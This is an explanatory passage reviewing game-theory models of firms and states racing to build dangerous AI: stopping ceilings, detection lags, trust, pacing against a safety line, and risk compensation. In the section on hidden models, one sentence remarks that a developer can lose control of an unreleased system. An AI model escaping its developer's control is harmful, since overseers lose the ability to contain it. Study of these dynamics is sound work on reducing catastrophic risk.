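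The other imaginary rival has kept level with the firm until now but will go no further. Each firm then has half the market, so G is 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8. The firm would stop when the hazard reaches 0.8, at x = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.47. This is the *ceiling*. In the first version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh describe it as the stopping point of a firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop. Such a firm overestimates what it will gain from going on, so a firm with accurate expectations has no reason to go past the ceiling.

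The cumulative hazard between 0 and x is H = 0.5 × (e^(0.4x) − 1), and the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). The table shows how this chance changes with the strength of the rivalry.

| Strength of rivalry (γ) | Floor | Chance of disaster by the floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 22% | 1.01 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 45% | 2.53 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 44% | 3.47 | 78% |
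| 2 | 1.60 | 36% | 4.68 | 94% |

Without rivalry, each firm gets half the prize whatever it does, and the floor and ceiling are both at 1.01. Stronger rivalry always raises the ceiling. It raises the floor at first and then lowers it, because a firm far ahead of its rival soon has almost the whole market and little left to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states that compete to deploy a dangerous military technology. Its abstract likewise reports that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

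The two firms would also choose a level of 1.01 if they could bind themselves to a common limit. When they advance together, neither gains customers from the other, so each firm's profit grows only by β. This limit is best for the firms, but not necessarily for a planner, who would also count what customers gain and what everyone else would lose in a disaster.

### Why the race stays within these limits

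If each firm instantly sees the other stop, no equilibrium goes beyond the ceiling. Suppose first that a firm reaches the ceiling after its rival has stopped at or below it. Going on is worth even less to this firm than it would be against a rival at the same level, so it stops. Now suppose both firms reach the ceiling while still advancing. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, for the same reason, so either firm can end the race by stopping. A firm that goes on can do no better than it would against a rival that stayed put, and even that is worth less than stopping.

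The argument assumes that a more advanced rival never makes a firm's own progress less valuable in proportional terms. This assumption holds in the example, where an advancing rival takes customers whom the firm could win back.

The floor follows from the same assumption. The last firm to stop has a rival at level 0 or higher, so its gain from another step is at least as large as in the calculation of the floor. The firms also cannot stop together below the ceiling, because either would do better by continuing alone after the other stops. In equilibrium, therefore, either both firms stop at the ceiling, or one stops early and the other goes further but stops below the ceiling.

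With γ = 1, both firms stop at the ceiling in every equilibrium. The table shows why neither stops earlier. Values are in years of the initial prize, and the future is discounted at 10% a year.

| What the firms do | Value to the firm that stops first | Value to the other firm | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ever advances | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| Both stop at 1.01 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 22% |
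| One stops at 1.01 and the other goes on to 2.34 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 54% |
| Both stop at 3.47 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 78% |

In equilibrium, each firm is worse off than if neither had advanced. A firm that stopped alone at 1.01 would cut the chance of disaster from 78% to 54%, but lose almost half the value it could have had by racing to the ceiling.

In other models too, rivals respond only partly to one firm's restraint, but whether restraint is worthwhile differs between them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies labs that choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. When one lab limits this share, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds every lab. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which one company's credible commitment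 to caution slows its competitors and can leave all the companies better off. The cautious company stays in the race, whereas one that stops for good in Fudenberg and Koh's model can never win back the customers it loses.

The kind of problem the firms face changes as they advance. In the example, there are three ranges:

- Below 1.01, both firms would rather advance together than stop together, so they have nothing to negotiate. The online discussion of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calls this case "deadlock" and places it where the danger is very low.
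- Between 1.01 and 3.47, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain from stopping together, but each would rather continue even if it knew that the other was stopping.
- Above 3.47, they are in a coordination game. Each wants to stop if the other does, and only has to be sure that it will.

Instant observation solves the coordination game but not the prisoner's dilemma. So good monitoring alone keeps these firms from passing 3.47, but it doesn't bring them back to 1.01.

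A strong rivalry can produce the other form of equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh's calculations include an equilibrium in which one firm has the role of stopping first. Once γ is above about 1.8, this firm stops well before the ceiling and its rival continues alone for a while. The firm that stops loses many of its customers, but the race ends sooner.

The distance between the floor and the ceiling also depends on how firms compete. In another of the paper's examples, progress lowers each firm's production costs, and prices fall as the firms sell more. With a constant hazard of 50% a year, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling 0.59, so the point where the race ends is nearly fixed. Two firms that could make binding commitments would not start this race, because competition passes most of the savings on to customers. A planner might still want them to start, since customers benefit from lower prices.

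### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm may stop without its rival noticing, because training runs are private and an announcement may not be credible. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that news of a stop arrives after a random detection lag. Until the news arrives, its chance of arriving stays constant, at a rate of ω per year, so the average lag is 1/ω years. The firm then learns that its rival has stopped, but not when.

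Fudenberg and Koh study the effect in a simpler race, where a firm's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks by β for each unit of its rival's. (This β is different from the one in the contest.) Because the hazard λ is constant and greater than α, each firm would stop immediately if it knew the other was stopping too, and the ceiling is the starting level. They set α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and the discount rate r = 0.1.

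If both firms race forever, disaster is certain, but each earns profits until then. Profits grow at a rate of α − β, so in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, racing is worth

1/(r + λ − α + β), or 1.18.

A firm that stops first has no further growth and loses β a year to its rival, while the danger continues until the rival notices and stops too. From then on, the firm keeps whatever profit it has left, which is worth 1/r times its yearly amount. Stopping first is therefore worth

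(1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β).

This is greater than the value of racing only if ω is above the critical detection rate rα/(λ − α + β). With these numbers, the critical rate is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15 per year, which means an average lag of 15 years. If the average lag is longer than this, racing forever is an equilibrium, and if it is shorter, both firms stop at some point in every equilibrium. The numbers do not satisfy the paper's stated condition that r be greater than α − β, but the formula still holds because the high hazard keeps all of these values finite.

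The 15-year limit on the average lag is lenient because it assumes extreme danger. With a hazard of 1, a race has only a 37% chance of lasting a year, so a firm gives up little by stopping. The limit falls to 7 years if the hazard is 0.6, and to 5 years if the hazard is 1 but the firms discount the future at 30% a year. The critical rate approaches zero as the hazard rises, so if a technology kept getting more dangerous without limit, even very slow news would eventually be fast enough, though the firms would probably not survive that long.

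Even if news that a rival has stopped arrives fast enough to rule out racing forever, firms can still take a long time to stop, because each would rather stop second than first. When one firm stops, its rival keeps racing until it hears the news and gains customers in the meantime. The table compares this with stopping first.

| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
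|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 1 week | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Stopping together is best, with a value of 10 to each firm. If both firms trust that they will stop on the same date, they do so, however slow the news is. Without a date that both trust, they may fall into a *war of attrition*, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

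Faster news shortens this war by reducing the gain from holding out. With an average lag of a month, stopping second is worth about 0.5 more than stopping first. Each firm loses about 7.5 for every year that both race on, so a joint delay of 26 days cancels the whole gain. The gain shrinks in proportion to the lag, while the loss per day of delay stays the same, so the expected overshoot of the ceiling is of the same order as the detection lag.

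The expected overshoot is of the same order as the average lag, but Fudenberg and Koh's proof does not rule out one many times longer. Their upper limit on the expected overshoot applies in this race when the average lag is below about 20 days. The limit is about five months for a lag of a week and about 15 days for a lag of a day. With a hazard of 1, these delays would mean a risk of disaster of up to 34% and 4% respectively. The true overshoot may be much smaller.

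### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival thinks as it does. Now suppose that each firm assigns probability p to its rival being rational in this sense, and 1 − p to its rival never stopping. A rival might never stop because it refuses to believe in the danger, or because its leaders want to win whatever the consequences. Fudenberg and Koh express each firm's trust in its rival as the odds p/(1 − p).

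Doubt makes stopping riskier. A firm that stops beside a rival who never will has a value of 0.74, compared with 1.18 if it had raced too. Whether the firm takes this risk depends on how likely the rival is to respond and how soon. With an average lag of 40 months, there are three zones of trust:

- If p is below about 7%, nobody ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- If p is between 7% and 26%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop together at once, and another in which they race forever. Neither firm is willing to stop unless it expects the other to stop at the same time.
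- If p is above 26%, a rational firm would rather stop first than race forever. Rational firms may still hold out for some time, but racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium. The chance that two rational firms both do so falls at least as fast as the square of the odds, so doubling the odds divides the upper limit by four.

These probabilities are surprisingly low, partly because racing is so bad in this example that a firm loses little by stopping even if its rival does not respond. With an average lag of a year, every equilibrium ends in disaster if p is below about 11%. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, this cutoff would be about 25%. A less dangerous race can therefore require more trust to stop, because a firm that stops loses more if its rival does not respond.

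Faster detection makes it more attractive to stop first, but also more attractive to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. The table shows both effects for a firm that puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09, a probability of about 8%.

| Average detection lag | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first, with no agreed date | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
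| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 4 months | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

The two columns after the lag assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date. With a lag of 40 months, the firm should stop then too, because confirming that the rival has stopped would take too long. With a lag of a year, it should keep racing until it has proof, so that it doesn't fall behind a rival that never stops. But a rational rival reasons the same way, so both keep racing and neither ever gets that proof.

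The last two columns apply when a rational rival stops only after it learns that the firm has stopped. Stopping first is better than racing forever only if the rival learns of the stop quickly enough, and a lag of four months is short enough. With that lag, one firm can stop and rely on a rational rival to follow. This is an equilibrium even though an agreement to stop together would still fail.

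At these odds, the firms cannot stop together if the detection rate is above about 0.43 a year (an average lag of 2.3 years). Stopping first is worthwhile only if the rate is above about 1.79 a year (an average lag of less than seven months). Between these two rates, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though the firms observe each other better than at the lower rates where they could stop together.

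A firm with more trust in its rival, above a probability of about 12% (odds of 0.13), doesn't face such a gap, because stopping first becomes worthwhile before joint stopping fails. Below a probability of about 5% (odds of 0.05), a firm never finds stopping first worthwhile, even with nearly instant news, so better monitoring can't help it unless something else persuades it that its rival might stop.

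According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revealing rivals' capabilities can also lower or raise risk. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to compete if they discover they are close. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms always know each other's level while both are advancing, so their result depends only on when a firm learns that its rival has stopped.

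### More firms, or unequal ones

Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the ceiling works for any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop and that the last one will have no reason to continue. But the ceiling rises with the number of firms. When n equal firms compete, each has a share of 1/n and can win customers from all the others, so the gain from another step is 0.3 + (1 − 1/n).

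| Number of firms | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 3 | 3.94 | 85% |
| 10 | 4.48 | 92% |

Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, even if their number does not affect the danger from a given level of research.

Having more firms may itself add danger, since each could make its own fatal mistake. The paper's appendix shows that this extra danger does not lower the ceiling. The last firm to stop faces only the hazard it creates itself, so the ceiling depends only on the hazard from a single advancing firm. If each of the two firms in the contest added the full hazard, the ceiling would stay at 3.47, but the chance of disaster by that point would rise from 78% to 95%.

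Early stopping has a problem that does not appear when firms are assumed to be equal. If a leader stops for good at level 2 while its rival is one unit behind, the rival can catch up without danger, because the leader has already shown that those levels are safe. The rival then has the same reasons to go on as any firm that is even with a stopped rival, so it continues to about 2.79.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race between states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. According to its abstract, when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

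### When the firms disagree about the danger

Both firms in the model know the hazard at every level but not where the threshold lies. In practice, developers disagree widely about the danger. Suppose one firm in the contest believes the hazard is half its true size. If its rival is equally advanced, that firm would not stop until level 5.20, where the chance of disaster is 97%.

The better-informed firm can then no longer rely on the argument that keeps the race below 3.47, because if it stops there, the optimist sees this and continues anyway. For a while, the optimist behaves like a rival that never stops, even though it is rational given its beliefs. Sharing evidence about the danger could therefore build as much trust as monitoring does, at least when the firms disagree about facts.

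### When stopping does not end the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that only further development is dangerous. Their appendix also considers the opposite case, where the hazard reached at the frontier continues forever after both firms have stopped. Disaster is then certain in the end, and the firms can only influence how soon it comes. Stopping at level x is worth the firm's profit divided by r + λ(x), so a further step is costly only because it raises the hazard. The condition for the ceiling becomes

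G = λ′(x)/(r + λ(x)),

where λ′(x) is the increase in the hazard per unit of level.

In the contest with γ = 1, the hazard grows at a proportional rate of 0.4 per unit, so the right-hand side of the condition is always below 0.4. G is 0.8 for two firms at the same level, so the condition never holds and the theorem sets no upper limit on the race. The firms already face a danger they cannot remove, and adding a little to it matters less to each firm than winning customers. This resembles the fatalism in Liski and Salanié's model. But if the firms could commit to a common limit, they would still stop at 1.01.

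Lasting danger can also shorten the race. If the hazard started at 0.2 but grew by a proportion of 1 per unit, the ceiling would be 1.39 when stopping ends the danger and 0.69 when it does not. Each step then adds a large hazard that the firms face in every later year, so they have more reason to stop early. Predicting how far a race will go therefore requires knowing both how large the danger from existing systems is now and how fast it would grow.

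Real AI systems probably combine both kinds of danger. In Gan's main scenario, half of the total hazard at full speed comes from using powerful models and half from training stronger ones. Gan assumed this split, and no one has yet measured the real one.

### When stopping is not final

Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is final because rebuilding teams and infrastructure is expensive. A firm that only pauses usually keeps both, so the assumption fits an exit from the race better than a pause. Finality makes stopping first riskier, because the firm cannot restart if its rival does not follow. But it also makes a stop credible, which matters just as much. The rival at the ceiling stops because it knows that the other firm cannot return and overtake it. If restarting were cheap, each firm would also have to worry about whether the other would stay stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study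 this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can pause and resume.

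## An AI race in which safety research can catch up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can slow down, pause and restart whenever they like. Safety research and other preparations advance at a steady speed, and a disaster can happen only while the frontier is ahead of these preparations.

### A moving line that both firms can see

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and a period at full speed raises its capability by 1. The *safety line* rises by g each period, where g is between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed gains capability faster than the line rises. There is no risk of disaster at or below the line. Above the line, both firms face a risk of disaster each period that stays the same or grows with the distance from it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

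Both firms can see the line, unlike an unknown threshold, but they don't know when a disaster will strike if they are above it. A pause also takes longer to remove the danger. Users who stop at a proven level of the reservoir are safe at once, but a frontier paused 0.2 above a line that rises by 0.5 a period stays dangerous for another 0.4 periods.

As in the simpler race of *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by a proportion β for each unit of its rival's. Here α is larger than β, so both firms gain when they advance together. In the example used below, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and the discount rate r is 3 per period. The discount rate is high because a period can last many years. If the firms discount the future at 10% a year, a period lasts 30 years, and a hazard of 0.9 per period is 3% a year.

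### The two cutoffs

Suppose both firms are on the line. If they pace, they advance at speed g without danger, and their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). In multiples of a firm's current profit, this is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40.

If they race forever and the hazard above the line is always λ, their profits grow at the faster rate of α − β until disaster strikes. Racing is then worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

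When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the line the same value. It is a weighted average of the hazards firms face during the race, with the most weight on the earliest. In one of the paper's illustrations, the hazard reaches 3.2 after one period of racing, but the effective hazard is only 0.9 because discounting and the chance of an earlier disaster give later hazards little weight.

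The first cutoff is the effective hazard below which racing is worth more than pacing. It equals (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that the firms get by racing together, which is 0.5 in the example. Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last, because either firm can get at least the value of racing together by choosing to race. The worst its rival can do is race too.

The second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever the firm does. Suppose the firm is on the line and far ahead. If it paces, its profit grows at rate gα from its own progress and shrinks at rate β from its rival's, so pacing is worth 1/(r + β − gα), or 0.33. Racing is worth more if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. This cutoff is higher than the first because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth without slowing its rival.

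| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | All-out racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

The last column covers equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on where both firms and the line are now. At 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless.

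When the firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the other keeps pushing the frontier. Racing is therefore still the best response to a rival that is certain to race. But a rival's plan to always race isn't believable at a hazard of 1.2, because if it ever had a lead on the line, it would do better to pace for a while as the other firm caught up. Fudenberg and Koh require each firm's plan to make sense from every position, even one the firms never reach, so they rule out a plan to race everywhere.

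### Waiting for a rival or leaving it behind

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses between waiting for it and racing on. In the paper's illustration, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the line with a lead of 0.1. If the leader paces, the gap closes in 0.2 periods. The table gives the value of each outcome to the leader, in multiples of its current profit.

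| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader paces until its rival catches up, then both pace | 0.370 |
| Both race forever | 0.345 |
| The leader paces until its rival catches up, then both race | 0.340 |

The leader makes the same sacrifice in the first and third rows, and benefits from it only if the follower will pace afterward. The follower has good reason to hurry, because the leader gives up more by waiting when the follower is slow.

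A longer lead makes the leader less willing to wait. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the line, a leader on the line waits if its rival is at most 0.29 behind and races forever if the rival is further behind. Above the second cutoff, a leader on the line waits no matter how far behind its rival is.

Waiting is harder to justify if the frontier has already passed the line, because the firms give up growth during the pause and are still exposed to the danger. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 periods, or less than four years if a period lasts 30 years. If safety is further behind, they race until disaster strikes, although the same firms would have paced if they had started on the line. A greater danger encourages restraint mainly while safety is still close, since even a hazard of 3 extends the longest acceptable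 pause only to about a third of a period.

A leader above the line may also race a little further before pausing. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh where the hazard grows with distance, this is the best plan. While both firms race, the leader's profit keeps growing and its lead stays the same. The leader then pauses until its rival and the safety line have caught up.

The firms can also keep each other pacing by responding to past behavior. Suppose both promise to pace until either one departs from the line, and then to race forever. At a constant hazard of 0.9, continuing to pace is worth 0.40 to a firm, while departing is worth at most 0.345. The threat is credible in one sense, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a threat can support pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing, provided the hazard never exceeds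 (1 − g)α.

The threat has the same weakness as the one Diekert suggested for water users, since both firms would rather forgive a small departure than race to disaster. The first pacing equilibrium does not need such a punishment, because a firm that leaves the line knows that its rival will chase it and that it can keep its lead only by racing forever.

If two firms are patient enough that r + λ is below α, they may do better for themselves by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. Each firm's profits during its own turns then outweigh both the waiting and the added danger. The example does not meet this condition, since r alone is larger than α.

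### Models that stay hidden

A firm can respond to a rival's departure only if it finds out about it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, creates no danger and stays hidden from the rival. A firm that secretly starts to race gains a lead of 1 − g for each period of the lag before its rival can react.

If the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, as before. If it is between the cutoffs, pacing works up to a maximum lag, provided the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α. The table applies the paper's condition to the example with a constant hazard above the line.

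| Hazard above the line | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.8 | 0.35 periods |
| 0.9 | 0.61 periods |
| 1 or more | Pacing survives at any lag |

At a hazard of 0.9 and the longest tolerable lag, a cheating firm would gain a lead of about 0.3. Its profit would then be 36% higher than if its rival had kept level, and would stay that much higher until disaster struck. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so a much smaller lead is enough to tempt a firm to cheat.

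Shorter lags make pacing possible but do not guarantee it, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag in this version, even when the hazard is above 1. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test for equilibrium here, which does not require each firm's plan to still make sense after an unexpected event. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator reveal their internal progress.

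The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful for AI, because a developer can lose control of a system it has never released. If hidden models were dangerous, a secret race could end in disaster before the rival had seen anything to respond to.

### Why a smaller danger can be worse

At a constant hazard of 0.6, the two firms can pace along the line and face no danger. At 0.4, they race, and the chance of disaster is 33% in the first period, 55% over two periods, and 100% eventually. Making the technology less dangerous at any given distance above the line can therefore raise the total risk from zero to 100%.

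At 0.4, each firm gets more when both race than when both pace, so they would race even if they could sign a binding contract. This is a deadlock, like the early stage of the race in *Racing to Ruin*, rather than a failure of trust. A planner might still want both firms to pace.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the danger is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only possible outcome. In the example with a hazard of 0.4, the discount rate would have to be above 4.6. At lower rates, the proof shows only that the firms cannot pace forever, not that they must always race.

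They can also limit the danger in every equilibrium if r > α and g > 1/2. A firm that pauses is guaranteed a minimum value because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. A path with too much danger would give at least one firm less than that minimum, so it cannot be an equilibrium.

Safety work can make pacing easier or harder to sustain, depending on whether it speeds up safety or lowers the hazard. Suppose the speed of safety, g, is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.6, so that both racing and pacing are equilibria. If new methods cut the hazard to 0.4 by making it less deadly to be above the line, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If they instead raise g to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. The hazard is then above both, so all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety helps because pacing firms give up less growth.

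But faster safety research cannot always remove the racing equilibrium. Firms that race pull ahead of a fast-moving line only slowly, so if the hazard grows in proportion to their distance past the line, it also grows slowly. In the example, if the hazard rises by less than 4 for each unit of distance, all-out racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close g comes to 1.

Gan finds a milder version of the same problem. In that model, safety research gradually lowers the hazard at all later levels of capability. Making this research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs didn't change their speed. But a delay would then remove less danger, so racing labs raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. Faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit here,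 whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can more than cancel it.

### States that can wait for a safer version

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reached a similar conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), using an earlier model of military competition. In the model, two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level, the technology is safe and always works.

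A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race reduces a state's payoff by e, which is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the two states. Waiting increases safety, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a rival may win in the meantime.

In one example, the leader is at the second level of knowledge and the laggard at the first. The chance of moving up is 25% a period, the enmity is 0.3, and the weaker, better-understood version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If deploying the most capable version carries a 22% risk, both states wait. If the laggard catches up before anyone reaches the third level, both deploy the weaker version. The paper's probabilities imply that such a race ends in disaster about 4% of the time.

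Suppose researchers cut the risk of the most capable version from 22% to 16%. Both states then deploy their most capable versions immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%. Even if researchers cut the risk to 5%, the chance of disaster would still be slightly above 5%. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

The three researchers call this *risk compensation*. They suggest that scientists should sometimes delay sharing small safety improvements to weapons until they can offer a large one. The advice applies less to bitter enemies, because they may already be deploying their riskiest versions, and making those safer is more likely to reduce the total risk.

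The two models also differ in which competitors can cause a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower adds no danger because the risk depends only on the frontier. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard can cause a disaster by deploying something it barely understands, so helping a rival catch up could make a race either safer or more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology works reasonably well, the laggard takes that gamble, and catching up lowers the risk of disaster. If enmity is lower or its technology is weaker, it waits when behind, so catching up raises the risk.

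### Whether safety advances at its own speed

In both models, safety improves at the same rate whatever the competitors do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses two reasons to doubt this. Racing may help safety research if that research depends on progress at the frontier. Results from weak models may not hold for strong ones, and strong models may be able to do much of the research themselves. But racing may also slow safety research, because it takes away time and labor. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each model before a stronger one replaces it, and competition draws people and computing power into capability work.

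The cutoffs can show how much the first reason matters. In every row of the table, safety advances at 0.5 when the frontier races, but how much safety depends on the frontier varies from row to row. The fastest safe pace is the highest speed at which the frontier can stay on the line.

| Speed of safety | Fastest safe pace | First cutoff | Second cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, whatever the firms do | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
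| 0.25 plus a quarter of the frontier's speed | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Half the frontier's speed | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The more safety research depends on frontier progress, the greater the danger must be before firms will pace themselves. In the last row, safety research stops whenever the frontier stops, so a pause never lets it catch up. The firms can then stay on the line only by giving up all progress, and at an effective hazard of 0.9 they prefer to race.

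The second reason has the opposite effect. Suppose safety research still advances at 0.5 when the frontier moves at 0.5, but slows to 0.25 when the frontier races. A race then leads into danger more quickly. In the illustration where the hazard grows with distance, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.2, and all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. Racing becomes less attractive to the racers because it harms safety research, as long as they notice the harm and the hazard does grow with distance.

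Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, without measurements, that the second reason is strong enough that racing leaves the world with less safety research by the time AI reaches each level of capability. The answer may change over time, because safety progress would depend more on frontier AI if automated researchers did some of the work.

In Gan's model, half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that a lab devotes to safety. Quadrupling that share from its usual level therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. At the usual share, a year of learning cuts the hazard at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. Without any learning, delay would only prolong exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development. Gan chose the form of this relationship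 and fitted the speed of learning to a published scenario, so these numbers are not evidence of how quickly real safety research advances.

If firms could speed up safety research themselves, they would probably do too little of it, because a firm would bear the whole cost of moving the threshold while both firms would benefit.

They also have to know where the line is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar model by Joe Carlsmith, in which developers must keep testing both what their systems can do and how much capability they can handle safely. In the illustration where the hazard grows with distance past the line, firms that always placed the line 0.05 too high would think they faced no risk when they had a 27% chance of disaster each period.

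## Whether a larger shared loss or an early disaster slows a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, fear of a disaster can make firms hold back, and a greater danger often makes them stop sooner. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues instead that if a catastrophe would hurt all the competitors equally, its size has no effect on when they deploy a dangerous technology.

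### How a shared loss cancels

Tan's model has two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The leader deploys first, at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

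leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player wants to deploy first if leading is worth more than following. The player is indifferent when

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves V = I/((1 − 2S)π). Each player wants to deploy before the other once the prize is worth more than this value.

A leader who compared deployment with no deployment at all would require a prize of at least (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), the point where its own payoff becomes positive. Tan calls the range between the two values the *suicide region*, because players there deploy at an expected loss. A planner who counts both players' losses would require a still larger prize, (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. The table shows all three values for I = 10, π = 80% and S = 0.

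| Loss to each player (D) | Prize at which rivals deploy | Prize at which the leader breaks even | Prize at which a planner deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

A larger loss widens the suicide region without changing when the rivals deploy, so more of their deployments are bad bets. A higher chance of disaster does deter them a little, because it makes them less likely to win the prize. If π fell from 80% to 50%, they would wait for a prize of 20 instead of 12.5.

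### When the loss does not cancel

The whole result depends on an assumption built into the follower's payoff, that if one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack preserves the peace, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In the AGI race, Tan argues, waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe.

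Suppose instead that a player who waits expects the rival to deploy with probability ρ, and that both get zero if neither deploys. With S = 0, deploying is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − ρ)(1 − π)D)/π.

The loss cancels only if ρ is exactly 1. If there is a 10% chance that the rival will hold back too, the player needs a prize of 15 when D is 100, 37.5 when D is 1,000 and 262.5 when D is 10,000. A large enough loss therefore deters anyone who thinks restraint has some chance of working.

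Restraint can also help by delaying a deployment that it cannot prevent. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time. If waiting delays deployment by a year, and that year's research cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 16%, the required prize is 17.5 for a loss of 100 and 62.5 for a loss of 1,000.

This explains why Fudenberg and Koh find that danger can stop a race. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and stop too, which ends the danger. In Gan's model, which lies between these cases, each of three labs controls a third of the total hazard, so a lab that slows down reduces only part of the danger it faces.

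Even with Tan's own payoffs, restraint can be an equilibrium if the players can choose never to deploy. If D is 100 and the prize is 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, while both get zero if neither deploys. A player who is confident that the rival will wait should therefore wait too. Tan cites a RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that found stable cooperation when the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the players in that study have not yet started racing, whereas in the AGI race each player already takes the other's acceleration for granted. The disagreement is therefore about whether a rival would still respond to restraint, which depends on politics and monitoring and can't be settled from the payoffs alone.

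A larger loss can speed up a race if the players distrust each other's safety work. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%. It expects that deploying first will reduce the chance of disaster by five percentage points. Tan calls the value of this reduction the *savior premium*. It lowers the required prize from 12.5 to 6.25 if the loss D is 100, and to zero if D is 200. If two players each believe this about the other, both will hurry, although at least one of them must be wrong.

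### Four situations for two states

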